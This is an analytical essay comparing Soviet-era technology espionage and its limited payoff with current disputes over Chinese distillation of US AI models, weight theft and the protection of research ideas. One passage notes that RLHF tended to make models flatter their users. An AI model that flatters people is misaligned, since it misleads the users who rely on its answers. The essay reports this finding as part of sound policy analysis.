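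Visits were another lawful route. During détente, the two governments set up joint commissions on subjects such as farming and computers, and Soviet specialists toured American companies. Weiss recalls that about a third of one 100-person agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. Leading figures of the Soviet computer and electronics industry once obtained a visa to see a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the itinerary, too late for the Defense Department to object.

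Open sources contributed less to the most significant Soviet acquisitions than to acquisitions overall. The collectors who worked mainly in the open, such as the Academy of Sciences, helped fill about a fifth of the satisfied VPK requirements but only about 5 percent of the most significant ones. Companies or governments limited access to between 10 and 20 percent of the unclassified documents, so with the classified documents, 19 to 28 percent of the total was under some restriction. Among the acquisitions the Soviets judged most significant, probably at least 70 percent were restricted. That figure includes equipment as well as documents, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Western governments were mostly restricting the right things and were less good at keeping them from the Soviets.

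### The Corson report and NSDD-189

By 1982 some American officials wanted to restrict unclassified research too. Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared the KGB's network to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner". That August the Defense Department intervened at an optics conference in San Diego that Soviet and East European visitors were attending. Speakers withdrew more than 150 of the 626 planned papers, many at a few days' notice. *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear* (Ackland and Atlas, 1982) reports that officials stopped Hajime Sakai, a professor, from presenting two papers that he said drew on open literature.

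A panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, had by then finished studying the same question for the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation. Its report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), found that much American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but very little of it through universities or open science. Intelligence agencies gave the panel secret briefings but could not show it a case in which open scientific communication had damaged national security.

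The panel thought this was because Soviet weapons designers were conservative and secrecy inside the Soviet system kept scientists' findings from reaching them. A published result also rarely explains how to manufacture anything. Visitors learn that by working in a laboratory for months, so the panel worried more about long exchanges than about journals.

The panel admitted that its evidence was incomplete. The government had not begun studying the problem systematically until late 1981, and analysts could seldom trace information from an American laboratory to a Soviet weapon. The Pentagon's 1985 paper later supplied some of the missing examples, reporting that Soviet evaluators had rated certain conference material among their most significant acquisitions. But the 5 percent figure fits the panel's view that open science was a minor source of losses.

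Officials who favoured controls had a reasonable reply. They expected Soviet collectors to turn to universities as other routes closed, just as university research was moving closer to production techniques. The National Academies panel accepted that this could happen, particularly in microelectronics. It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all four of these tests:

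- It is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
- It has direct military uses, or is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

The government could consider classifying research that led quickly to military products. In the few remaining cases that met all four tests, it could bar citizens of certain countries from a project and take 60 days to comment on a manuscript, but it could not order changes.

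The National Academies panel preferred a strategy it called "security by accomplishment", in which a country stays ahead by inventing faster. American researchers freely shared what they knew about transistors in the early 1950s, and the panel credited that openness with the country's later superiority in electronics. Restrictions would also make sensitive fields less attractive to the best scientists and let errors go unnoticed for longer. The transistor is a favourable example for openness because Soviet industry was poor at turning published science into products. Openness would give less of an advantage against a rival that did this well.

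President Reagan largely took the panel's side. His directive NSDD-189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, is dated September 21, 1985, three days after Weinberger released the Pentagon's paper. It states that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." If national security requires control of federally funded work, the government should do so by classifying it, preferably deciding before it awards the grant.

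The directive counts applied science and engineering as fundamental research if researchers ordinarily publish the results. This was generous, because the Soviets wanted applied work from American universities much more than basic science. The directive also ruled out improvised restrictions like those the Pentagon had imposed as recently as that April. The Los Angeles Times' *Putting Science in the Dark* reports that the department restricted about 30 more optics papers that month and let some be presented only if foreigners left the room.

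But NSDD-189 allows exceptions under "applicable U.S. Statutes", which include export control law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned at the time that the directive contained a loophole. The directive protects a university paper on AI, but it does not cover proprietary research, such as the unpublished methods of OpenAI or Anthropic.

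### How distillation works

Customers who buy access to a model receive its outputs, and a competitor can train on them. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects, describes distillation, as the term is commonly used today, as using a stronger model's outputs to teach a weaker one.

A developer collects the stronger model's answers to a set of questions or tasks and discards poor ones, such as computer code that fails its tests. It then trains its own model to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, adjusting its weights to make the stronger model's wording more probable. The weaker model, or "student", never receives the weights of the stronger "teacher" model and can have a different architecture.

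The older, technical version uses more information. Suppose the teacher gives the next word a 60 percent chance of being "cold", 30 percent of being "cool" and 1 percent of being "hot". An ordinary answer might contain only the word "cold". The full set of probabilities also shows that "cool" was half as likely and "hot" was very unlikely. The student learns to match all of them by minimising −Σ p log q, where p is the teacher's probability for each possible token and q is the student's. Companies that sell access usually withhold most of these probabilities, but anyone who has a model's weights can calculate them.

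Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

### The September 2026 advisory

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, starting in late 2024 or earlier, and that the Chinese government was probably aware. It describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and says it significantly shortened their development times and cut their costs. The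 advisory's summary does not quantify either reduction.

China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to reporters, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with public release dates. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. R1 came out in January 2025, before several of the listed models existed. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which might explain some of the entries, but the list also includes Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out after mid-2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that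 OpenAI released for anyone to use. These problems do not refute the main allegation, but they are a reason for caution about the details.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the data it took from American models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that the figure covered only the final training run, and cites an estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. But buying the American models' answers would have added little. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $150,000. The agencies' point makes more sense if the "true cost" is what American companies spent to build models that could give those answers.

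### How much distillation explains

Billions of tokens is a fairly ordinary amount of data. RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* lists a public collection of reasoning examples, OpenThoughts 3, that contains about 10 billion tokens from 1.2 million prompts. That is 0.05 percent of the 20 trillion tokens a large model might process in its initial training. Size is a poor measure of value, however, because developers use such examples near the end of training, when a fairly small number of good ones can noticeably improve a model's coding or reasoning.

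The sharpest dispute has been over Moonshot's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter open-weight model released on July 17, 2026. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built it by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions hours later. The September advisory repeated the accusation, saying Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable data to train K3.

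Moonshot had already denied rumours that K3 was a distilled copy, and one of its executives, Huang Zhenxin, credited the model's original architecture (Li, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). The same article notes that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked the model's release, conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). Other researchers complained that Washington had shown no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

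*正听丨美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行* (Hu, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, cites the physicist Stephen Hsu's view that K3 is an original design built from scratch. That may well be true, but it does not rule out distillation from Fable, because a developer can train a model of any design on another model's answers. K3's results are better evidence that it was not simply distilled. It came first on a public ranking for website programming, ahead of the leading closed models, and a model that only imitated others would be unlikely to beat them. Anthropic had also switched Fable off for about half of the five weeks before K3's release, which left less time to collect its answers.

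Moonshot may therefore have used Fable's answers without getting most of K3's ability from them. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that ending distillation would be a temporary setback, worse for independent laboratories than for large Chinese technology companies with plenty of their own data. The public evidence suggests that distillation is a useful shortcut. The agencies have not published enough evidence to support the claim that it is the core of Chinese AI development.

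### What an open-weight release passes on

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives away far more than one that only provides the model's answers. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, modify it, remove its safeguards and distil it using its full probabilities. Engineers who study the weights can also work out some of the methods behind them. No control can recall the copies, which is one reason the abandoned American rule on weights exempted published models.

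Open-weight releases also make it harder to tell where a model's abilities came from. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects more developers to use strong open-weight models as teachers, so that they do not need Claude or GPT. If such a teacher had been trained on the outputs of a closed American model, some of that model's abilities would reach developers who had never been its customers.

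American companies also learn from Chinese ones. The American company Thinking Machines used training examples generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin the later training of its model Inkling, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Sequoia points out that this was lawful, whereas the terms for GPT and Claude prohibit comparable use of their answers. American companies can also read Moonshot's free technical report on K3, which describes methods that Moonshot says made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for K2, the previous year's model. The Corson panel made a similar point about Soviet science, which American researchers could follow partly because they kept up open contacts.

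Open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones by some months. A release therefore seldom gives away the newest capabilities, but it does give away the large part of a frontier model's abilities that earlier models already had.

### Ideas and the people who carry them

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "algorithmic insights" to mean the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. From 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, which cut it to roughly a third each year. If chip controls limited a country to a third of its rival's computing power, it could therefore, in principle, make up the difference by obtaining one year's worth of the rival's insights.

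Ideas are harder to protect than weights partly because the same training method may be recorded in code, internal documents and messages, and known to everyone who uses it. Some of the most valuable ideas are also very simple. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could have leaked in an overheard phone call. Other ideas leak through the product. Once a company sells a model that reasons at length before answering, competitors know that the approach works and can try to reproduce it.

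Publications can reveal more of how to build AI than they could of the technology the Corson panel examined. A paper on semiconductor physics was of little use without the manufacturing recipe, which visitors had to learn by practice. In AI, a few pages of mathematics or code can contain much of the recipe. Some AI methods are closer to Cold War know-how because they still depend on tens of thousands of lines of software and on engineers who know its quirks.

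RAND's study defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, based on the same five classes of attacker as its security levels for weights. ISL1 and ISL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal labels for sensitive information, a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and networks divided into separate parts. At ISL4 and ISL5, a company would need shielded, isolated offices, government-style vetting, and restrictions on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. The main principle from ISL2 upwards is compartmentalisation, which means letting as few people as possible know all of an important method.

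These measures add to the protection for the weights, but a company could protect its weights at the fourth level and its ideas only at the second. That may be sensible if it cannot run a productive laboratory at ISL4, although a spy would then naturally target the ideas. The 20 experts RAND consulted rated recruitment, careless conversation and similar human routes as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers.

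Employees who change jobs take ideas with them, mostly lawfully. Trade secret law forbids them to take confidential files or disclose secret methods, but they still remember which experiments failed. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Pay has tended to draw people towards American companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* puts early-career researchers' salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs, and notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Vetting rules that drove these researchers away could send more know-how to China than they kept from it.

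### What secrecy would cost

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Google gave up a head start, but could then use the improvements that many outside researchers made. A company at ISL4 would lose much of this exchange, and its own teams would find it harder to learn from one another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security for ideas to interfere with research more than security for weights, because protecting ideas means restricting people's daily conversations. A company whose main advantage is inventing faster than its rivals could lose more from these restrictions than from an occasional leak.

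Outside safety review would suffer too, because independent researchers cannot study the faults of a method they don't know about. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train models on people's judgements of the models' behaviour. Developers later used it to make chatbots more useful and better behaved. Because the method was public, independent researchers could study its faults, including a tendency to make models flatter their users.

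The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect a customer of distillation, but this defence could distort safety research. A safety researcher who sends thousands of unusual questions could easily look like such a customer, and might then publish findings about answers that the company had deliberately made worse. Companies could avoid this by registering outside evaluators and guaranteeing them unaltered answers. But they would then have a conflict of interest, because they would decide who counts as an evaluator and the evaluator's job is to criticise them.

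The Corson panel's four tests offer a reasonable way to limit secrecy in AI. Most AI research would pass the first two, since it develops quickly and has both civilian and military uses. But much of it would fail the fourth, because Chinese laboratories publish similar work. A few unpublished training methods at American companies might pass all four, which would make them the best candidates for strict compartments. The fourth test is hard to apply, though, because nobody outside a Chinese laboratory can be sure what it has discovered and kept secret.

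## Why stolen technology did not close the Soviet gap, and how weights differ

The Soviet Union was much better at collecting Western machines and blueprints than at absorbing them, which means putting the technology into production, maintaining it and improving on it. This is probably the main reason it stayed behind in electronics despite decades of successful collection. Stolen model weights require far less absorption than a stolen blueprint, but the thief still needs chips to run them, and the weights don't include instructions for building a better model.

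### Why factories were slow to use what they got

Soviet managers earned their bonuses by meeting output quotas. A manager who installed a new process had to stop the production line, retrain workers and fix faults, and so might miss the quota. If the process worked well, planners might raise the next quota. Western firms took similar risks but could keep the profits. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes Hanson, who found no counterpart to those rewards in Soviet enterprises.

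East Germany had the same problem. Its managers avoided using new inventions for fear of slowing output, and its research staff spent much of their time keeping existing production lines running, according to *Overcoming barriers to technology transfer* (Hipp, Jindra and Medase, 2024).

New processes also tend to need purer chemicals, tighter valves or finer tools from other industries. A Western manufacturer could replace a poor supplier, but a Soviet one depended on planners in several ministries and on suppliers that could often meet their quotas with shoddy goods. The Office of the Secretary of Defense also cited excessive secrecy and isolation from the West as causes, and doubted that even major economic reforms would end the Soviet need for Western innovation.

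The Soviet chemical industry could buy Western plants legally but stayed dependent on imported technology, which shows how much of the problem was internal. At one plant in Hanson's study, managers made the British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and turning three times counterclockwise. This may have been sensible for the managers, since nobody could blame them for a failure if they had followed the instructions exactly. But people who work that way learn little about why a process works, so they have trouble improving it.

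Western countries also bought chemical plants from one another, so repeat Soviet imports don't prove that the Soviet Union failed to absorb the technology. The imported plants produced chemicals, but Soviet industry mostly failed to build the next generation of plants itself.

### Copying computers and chips

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to base a family of computers, Ryad, on IBM's System/360. They copied the architecture, meaning the set of instructions the computer executes, and built the machines from their own components. Ryad computers could then run programs written for IBM machines, which gave Soviet users a large stock of software they did not have to write.

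IBM announced the System/360 in 1964. The first Ryad machines, which copied it, went into production around 1972, two years after IBM announced the System/360's successor, the System/370. In the mid-1970s the VPK assigned the KGB to get technical documents on three System/370 models and their operating system. The second Ryad series followed late in the decade, when IBM was again moving on. The historian Chris Miller, whose argument Lind and Mastanduno adopt, thinks copying condemned the Soviet Union to permanent backwardness, because technology had always advanced by the time a copy was ready.

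A copier who gets faster can shorten the lag, and old technology can still be useful. A missile designer might be content with a processor five years behind the best. The Office of the Secretary of Defense thought the Soviets had achieved adequacy in nearly all important military technologies but depended on the West for innovation. A strategy of copying cannot put a country ahead, however, and the Ryad program to copy IBM computers also drew engineers away from original Soviet designs.

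Chips were a harder test because the Soviets had to copy the object itself. Intel introduced its 8080 microprocessor in 1974, and Soviet industry was making a close copy of the 8080A version by the end of the decade. To copy a chip, engineers open its package, photograph the circuit, strip away one layer at a time with chemicals and redraw what they see. The 8080A had roughly 5,000 transistors, and Intel's 80386 of 1985 had 275,000. An engineer who traced and checked 50 transistors a day would need 100 working days for the 8080A and 5,500, or about 22 years, for the 80386. A team could divide the work and trace repeated blocks only once, so the real difference was smaller, but it kept growing as chips gained transistors.

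Photographs of a chip also show little about how to manufacture it, such as the temperatures, timings and purity of materials. Poor quality control ruined a larger share of chips as chips got larger. If one defect ruins a chip, and defects fall at random at a rate of D per square centimetre, the share of good chips of area A is e^(−DA). For a chip of 0.2 square centimetres, about the size of the 8080, a plant with one defect per square centimetre gets 82 percent good chips, and a plant with five gets 37 percent. For a chip of one square centimetre, about the size of the 80386, the shares are 37 percent and less than 1 percent. The dirtier plant can make the small chip at a higher cost, but can hardly make the large one. These defect rates are illustrative, but they show how a country could copy one generation of chips tolerably well and fail at a later one without its factories getting any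 worse.

East Germany had this problem. In November 1986 the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi, the state security ministry, for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered both in 1988, and Zeiss presented a working sample that September. East Germany never managed to produce the chip in quantity, while Japanese firms were already selling it in large volumes.

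### What East German spying achieved

The best quantitative evidence that the spying was worthwhile despite such cases comes from *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), which used the Stasi's own database of what its informants in the West had sent back. The database recorded the date, source and subject of 189,725 scientific and technical items from 2,968 informants. Half of the informants supplied four items or fewer, while one source at the East German embassy in Washington supplied 5,344.

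Glitz and Meyersson matched 151,627 of the items to 16 industrial sectors by keyword. They compared the flow of information with total factor productivity, which is the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The table shows averages for six of the sectors from 1970 to 1989, calculated from the study's online appendix. It uses output per worker instead, which is simpler to measure.

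| Sector | West German output per worker as a multiple of East German | Items received in three years per million euros of East German output |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and water | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Food and tobacco | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Machine building | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Chemicals | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Metalworking | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Computers, electronics and office machines | 7.2 | 5.3 |

Glitz and Meyersson tested whether a larger flow of information in a sector over three years led to a smaller productivity gap over the next three. They adjusted for the initial gap, patent applications in both countries, lasting differences between sectors, and events that affected all sectors in a given year. In the 2017 working paper, they estimated that one extra item per million euros of output reduced the gap by 0.049 on a logarithmic scale, or about 5 percent. The flow typically varied by 1.4 items, and an increase of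 that size corresponds to a reduction of about 7 percent.

The published study concludes that East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower in 1989 without the spying. In other words, spying raised it by about 15 percent, the figure in the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), which puts the returns at roughly 10 billion euros a year. By the working paper's measure, West German industry was still about 2.9 times as productive as East German industry in 1989. On that basis, East German productivity was about 35 percent of the West German level with spying and would have been about 30 percent without it.

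Electronics received by far the most help, with about two-thirds of the matched items, but the productivity gap still widened. West German electronics was 4.8 times as productive as East German electronics in 1972 and 5.2 times as productive in 1989. The working paper estimates that the ratio would have been 6.6 without spying.

That estimate may overstate how much espionage helped. An item of information helped most in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West German level, and had no clear effect in the quarter of cases where it was furthest behind. Electronics was one of the lagging sectors, but the simulation applied the average effect to every sector. The pattern fits the idea of absorption well, because engineers who nearly understand a technology can make better use of someone else's notes.

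Most of the benefit seems to have come from a few excellent items. Stasi evaluators gave a rating of "very valuable" to fewer than 3 percent of the items they graded, and these had by far the largest effect. But items rated low in value appeared to help more than those rated average, so the ratings were an imperfect guide to how much an item helped.

Spying also discouraged domestic research. One extra item per million euros of output was associated with 0.115 fewer East German patent applications per million over the next three years, compared with an average of about 0.31. In the working paper's simulation, East Germany would have produced more patents without spying, and these would have offset about a quarter of the loss from not spying.

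The true offset could be larger. Hipp and colleagues criticise the study for counting only patent applications from East Germany's industrial conglomerates, which leaves out those from research institutes and foreign inventors. In their own data, 10 percent more domestic patents were associated with about 0.4 percent higher productivity. But to show that patents caused the gains, they assume that West German patents affected East German productivity only through East German inventions. That is doubtful, because East German spies and engineers were also copying West German technology directly.

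### Did the spying cause the gains?

The main worry is that the Stasi did not choose its targets at random. An industry that the East German leadership made a priority probably got more spies, but also better engineers, scarce imports and more attention from planners. Its productivity might then have risen even if nobody had used the stolen documents.

Glitz and Meyersson tried to address this problem in two ways. First, they used only the information flows predicted from informants already active in 1970, before later priorities emerged. Second, they used the departure of productive informants, who may have retired or changed jobs for reasons unrelated to East German industry. Both methods gave larger effects than the main estimate. Neither is perfect, because where informants were placed in 1970 may reflect priorities that lasted, and West German counterintelligence may have caught more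 spies in industries that were advancing quickly.

They also checked whether the information flows predicted changes in the productivity gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, none of which received the Stasi's information. The flows mostly did not predict these changes. The result is therefore unlikely to merely reflect ups and downs in West German industry, but it could still have a cause inside East Germany, such as favouritism towards electronics.

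The statistical evidence is weaker than the size of the database suggests. The study has 240 observations, but they come from only 16 sectors, and observations from the same sector are not independent. Glitz and Meyersson allow for this in the online appendix, where they report that the main result would arise by chance about 3 times in 100 if spying had no effect. For the two methods meant to establish cause, the figures are about 23 and 14 in 100, well above the usual limit of 5.

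The result also depends on how one measures the flow of information. Dividing the number of items by the sector's output could create a false link, because a temporary slump would raise the ratio and the recovery that followed could look like an effect of the information. The study answers this objection fairly well, since the result holds when it divides by output from three years earlier or from 1970. But the result is no longer statistically significant when the study divides by the number of workers, simply counts items, or measures flows and changes over five years instead of three.

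The working paper's simulation implied a loss of about 6 percent without spying, less than half of the published 13.3 percent. A summary in the Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* gives a third figure, a gap 9.5 percent bigger. These versions differ too much for us to rely on any one figure. Spying probably helped East German industry somewhat, but it is very unlikely that it could have closed the gap. The study also measures civilian and military industry together, so we cannot use it to estimate how much the Soviet Union gained from the weapons designs that East Germany passed on.

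### What a stolen model needs in order to run

A thief who copies a weights file gets an exact copy, whatever the model's size, without having to reproduce a factory. Manufacturing problems such as low chip yields and badly finished valves therefore do not arise. The thief's engineers need to know the architecture, write or adapt software to run the model, and perhaps convert the numbers to suit different chips. Engineers who already run open-weight models do this sort of work routinely. Similarly, the Soviets could use IBM software as soon as they had a Ryad machine to run it on.

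A small operation needs only modest hardware. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, the size used to estimate how long a theft would take. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, has 1,128 gigabytes in total, which leaves 128 once the weights are loaded. The model also needs memory to keep track of each conversation or task. If a software agent on a long task needs 10 gigabytes, one server can run about 12 agents at once. Two servers can run about 125, because together they need only one copy of the weights.

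The two servers would cost about $560,000, based on the price of $281,000 each in the Lui smuggling indictment. An intelligence service could use them around the clock to search software for flaws or plan intrusions. Chip controls offer almost no protection against this, because no plausible level of enforcement would keep every pair of servers out of a large country.

Larger uses need far more hardware. At 125 agents for each pair of servers, a team of 10,000 agents would need 1,280 chips, costing about $45 million. Ordinary chatbot users need less memory each, so a pair might serve 500 of them at once. Serving a million people at once would then take 32,000 chips, costing about $1.1 billion, excluding buildings and electricity.

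These figures are rough, because agents differ widely in how much memory they need and better software could let each server run more of them. But the figures do suggest where chip controls matter. If the 8,500 or so chips that Lui allegedly smuggled were all H200s, they could run about 66,000 agents. That is plenty for spying and hacking, but too few to offer a popular chatbot or automate much of a large economy.

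### What a stolen model needs in order to improve

A stolen model stays as it was when it was taken unless the thief can improve it. Small changes, such as further training on a particular task, take much less computing power than the original training. Building a successor that outperforms it is harder, because the stolen file does not include the training data, the software that managed the training or the records of failed experiments. Training a successor also takes many chips. If 8,500 H200s can train a model in four months, training one that needs ten times as much computing in the same time takes 85,000.

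The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli give a reason to think that the Soviet experience still applies. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argue that weapons have become so complex that stealing the designs no longer helps a country much. Before the First World War, Germany needed only about three years to match Britain's new battleship, HMS *Dreadnought*. A modern stealth fighter depends on special materials, engines and software that have to work together, and much of the knowledge of how to combine them exists only in experienced organisations. Although Chinese hackers had stolen data on American aircraft, China's J-20 fighter entered service in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22, and at first used Russian engines.

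The argument that complexity protects technology from copying works well for advanced chips and the machines that make them. It also applies in part to training frontier models, where thousands of chips have to work together for months and engineers have to find faults quickly. But complexity gives no protection against someone who only wants to use a stolen model, because it is all in the file, which a thief can copy without understanding. Even for hardware, complexity only delays copying. By 2021 China was fitting its J-20 fighters with Chinese-made engines.

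Lind and Mastanduno, writing in 2025, think China absorbs technology far better than the Soviet Union did. Chinese firms compete with one another and with foreign companies, so a firm that ignores a better process may lose its customers. China now supplies about 80 percent of the world's solar cell exports and 80 percent of its lithium-ion batteries, after learning a good deal from foreign partners. But it may not absorb every technology equally well. At the time, Chinese chipmakers, which have had less access to foreign equipment, still got far fewer usable chips from their most advanced processes than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

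Evidence on recent thefts is mixed. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) examines 164 publicly known incidents involving American firms, about 80 percent of which benefited China. The victims' revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40 percent within five years, while firms that spies had targeted unsuccessfully saw no such decline. In the affected industries, American exports fell by 60 percent over a decade, but Chinese exports showed no net gain. Kao and Tadepalli interpret this as a sign that Chinese firms could not take full advantage of what they stole.

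That reading needs some caution. Chinese firms may have used the technology to supply customers at home, which export figures would miss. Worldwide exports in the same industries also fell by 10 percent. A theft seems unlikely to reduce trade worldwide, so some of these industries may have been declining for other reasons. The results for individual firms are more convincing than those for whole industries.

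The evidence that China can absorb stolen technology is more direct in AI, where Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories are already only months behind the American frontier. They have the engineers to study a stolen model and work out some of how its developers made it. The East German results suggest that such laboratories would gain the most from theft, because stolen information helped most where the gap was already small. A Chinese laboratory would therefore probably learn more from stolen weights than a Soviet institute learned from an Intel chip, although its supply of chips would limit how quickly it could train a successor.

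A country with no serious AI industry could run the stolen model on a few servers and get much the same answers from it. But without engineers able to study the model, it would learn little about building the next one.

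## Detecting and disrupting collection

Governments and companies can respond only to thefts they know about. For most of the 1970s, Western governments did not know that Soviet technology collection followed a central plan. They learned the details only after Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer in the KGB's Directorate T, began giving its documents to France in 1981. AI developers could face a similar delay, since copying a weights file leaves the original in place.

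### What Washington knew before Vetrov

The KGB created Directorate T in 1970 from a smaller department that dated from 1963. Weiss recalls that American intelligence agencies then had no instructions to look for technology espionage and few, if any, sources on it. A few officials suspected a plan from the way Soviet visitors behaved. One guest at Boeing had put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. The Commerce Department also discovered that Line X was using a dummy company to buy an embargoed computer, and officials filled the shipping container with sandbags instead. But when the suspicious officials asked for an investigation, they got replies such as "no evidence" and "no sources", which meant little because the agencies had hardly looked.

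By the end of the 1970s, Washington had more than anecdotes about Soviet technology collection, but still no view of the whole programme. Under President Carter, the CIA assigned staff to trace Western computers that had reached the Soviet defence industry. According to a Congressional Research Service document (1982), a former East European intelligence officer described in the late 1970s how his side collected technology for Moscow.

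Vetrov supplied one. He had worked in Paris from 1965 to 1970. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) reports that Jacques Prévost, a French electronics executive, helped him hide a drunken car crash from Soviet officials there. Prévost had ties to the DST, France's domestic counterintelligence service. Back in Moscow, Vetrov evaluated the material that Line X sent home. In 1980, disillusioned with Soviet life and perhaps resentful about his career, he contacted Prévost and offered to spy. He avoided France's foreign intelligence service because he believed the KGB had penetrated it. He passed secrets to the wife of a French military attaché by swapping shopping baskets with her in a Moscow market.

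Weiss puts the total at 4,000 documents and Oleson at 4,000 pages, which would be much less material. The papers listed more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB posts abroad and contained more than 100 leads to people those officers had recruited. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about the source in July 1981, and the CIA soon had the material. Vetrov's spying ended when he went to prison for stabbing a man to death in Moscow. The KGB discovered only later that he had been a spy, and executed him.

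### Expulsions

The CIA sent its deputy director to brief NATO governments, which began to expel Soviet officials. The Office of the Secretary of Defense counted 141 Soviets expelled from 25 countries in 1983, many of whom had posts connected with the Ministry of Foreign Trade. Oleson gives higher figures: 47 officials expelled from France, 150 Line X officers expelled from other countries, and another 200 whom the KGB withdrew before anyone could arrest or expel them. Oleson's figures total almost 400, but Line X had only about 300 officers abroad, so some of the 400 must have worked for other services or been counted twice.

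Vetrov's leads also exposed Westerners spying for the KGB. Oleson credits the leads with stopping Pierre Bourdiol, a French engineer who passed on information about the Ariane rocket, and Manfred Rotsch, head of planning at the West German aircraft company MBB. Bourdiol had worked for the KGB for ten years and Rotsch for 17 without their employers noticing, before one person with access to the collectors' records led investigators to them.

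### Feeding the collectors bad technology

Vetrov's papers included the list of items that Line X still wanted. As a second response, Weiss proposed to CIA director William Casey in January 1982 that American intelligence supply some of these items, altered so that they would pass inspection and fail later. Casey liked the idea and Reagan approved it. By Weiss's account, altered chips entered Soviet military equipment, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. Oleson adds that Texas Instruments let the KGB intercept a chip-testing machine in Rotterdam that would work for a few months and then fail.

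Weiss thought the plan would work even if a double agent betrayed it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything Line X had collected, including the genuine items. Even a low fault rate can make stolen technology hard to rely on. If 5 percent of stolen items are faulty and a weapons project uses 20 stolen items, the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent. The designers would have to test every item or do without the stolen items.

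But the Soviets could become suspicious only if they learned of the operation, and Weiss says they never detected it. The columnist William Safire claimed that they did come to suspect stolen software, and that it held up thousands of Soviet technicians. Oleson agrees that the Soviets eventually found out. He reports that Aldrich Ames, the CIA traitor, told the KGB the Americans might be supplying false data on the space shuttle. Both effects could have occurred at different times, but nobody has published figures for either.

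The shuttle is a poor example of successful deception. Soviet collectors had been gathering NASA's shuttle documents since the mid-1970s, years before the deception began. Although Weiss says the Soviet shuttle was a design NASA had rejected, it flew successfully without a crew in 1988.

### The disputed pipeline explosion

The most famous story about the operation is probably untrue. In a 2004 memoir, Thomas Reed, a former member of Reagan's National Security Council staff, wrote that the CIA had altered pipeline control software that the KGB was stealing from a Canadian company. The software supposedly ran normally for a while, then raised the pressure until a Siberian gas pipeline blew up in 1982 in the largest non-nuclear explosion ever seen from space.

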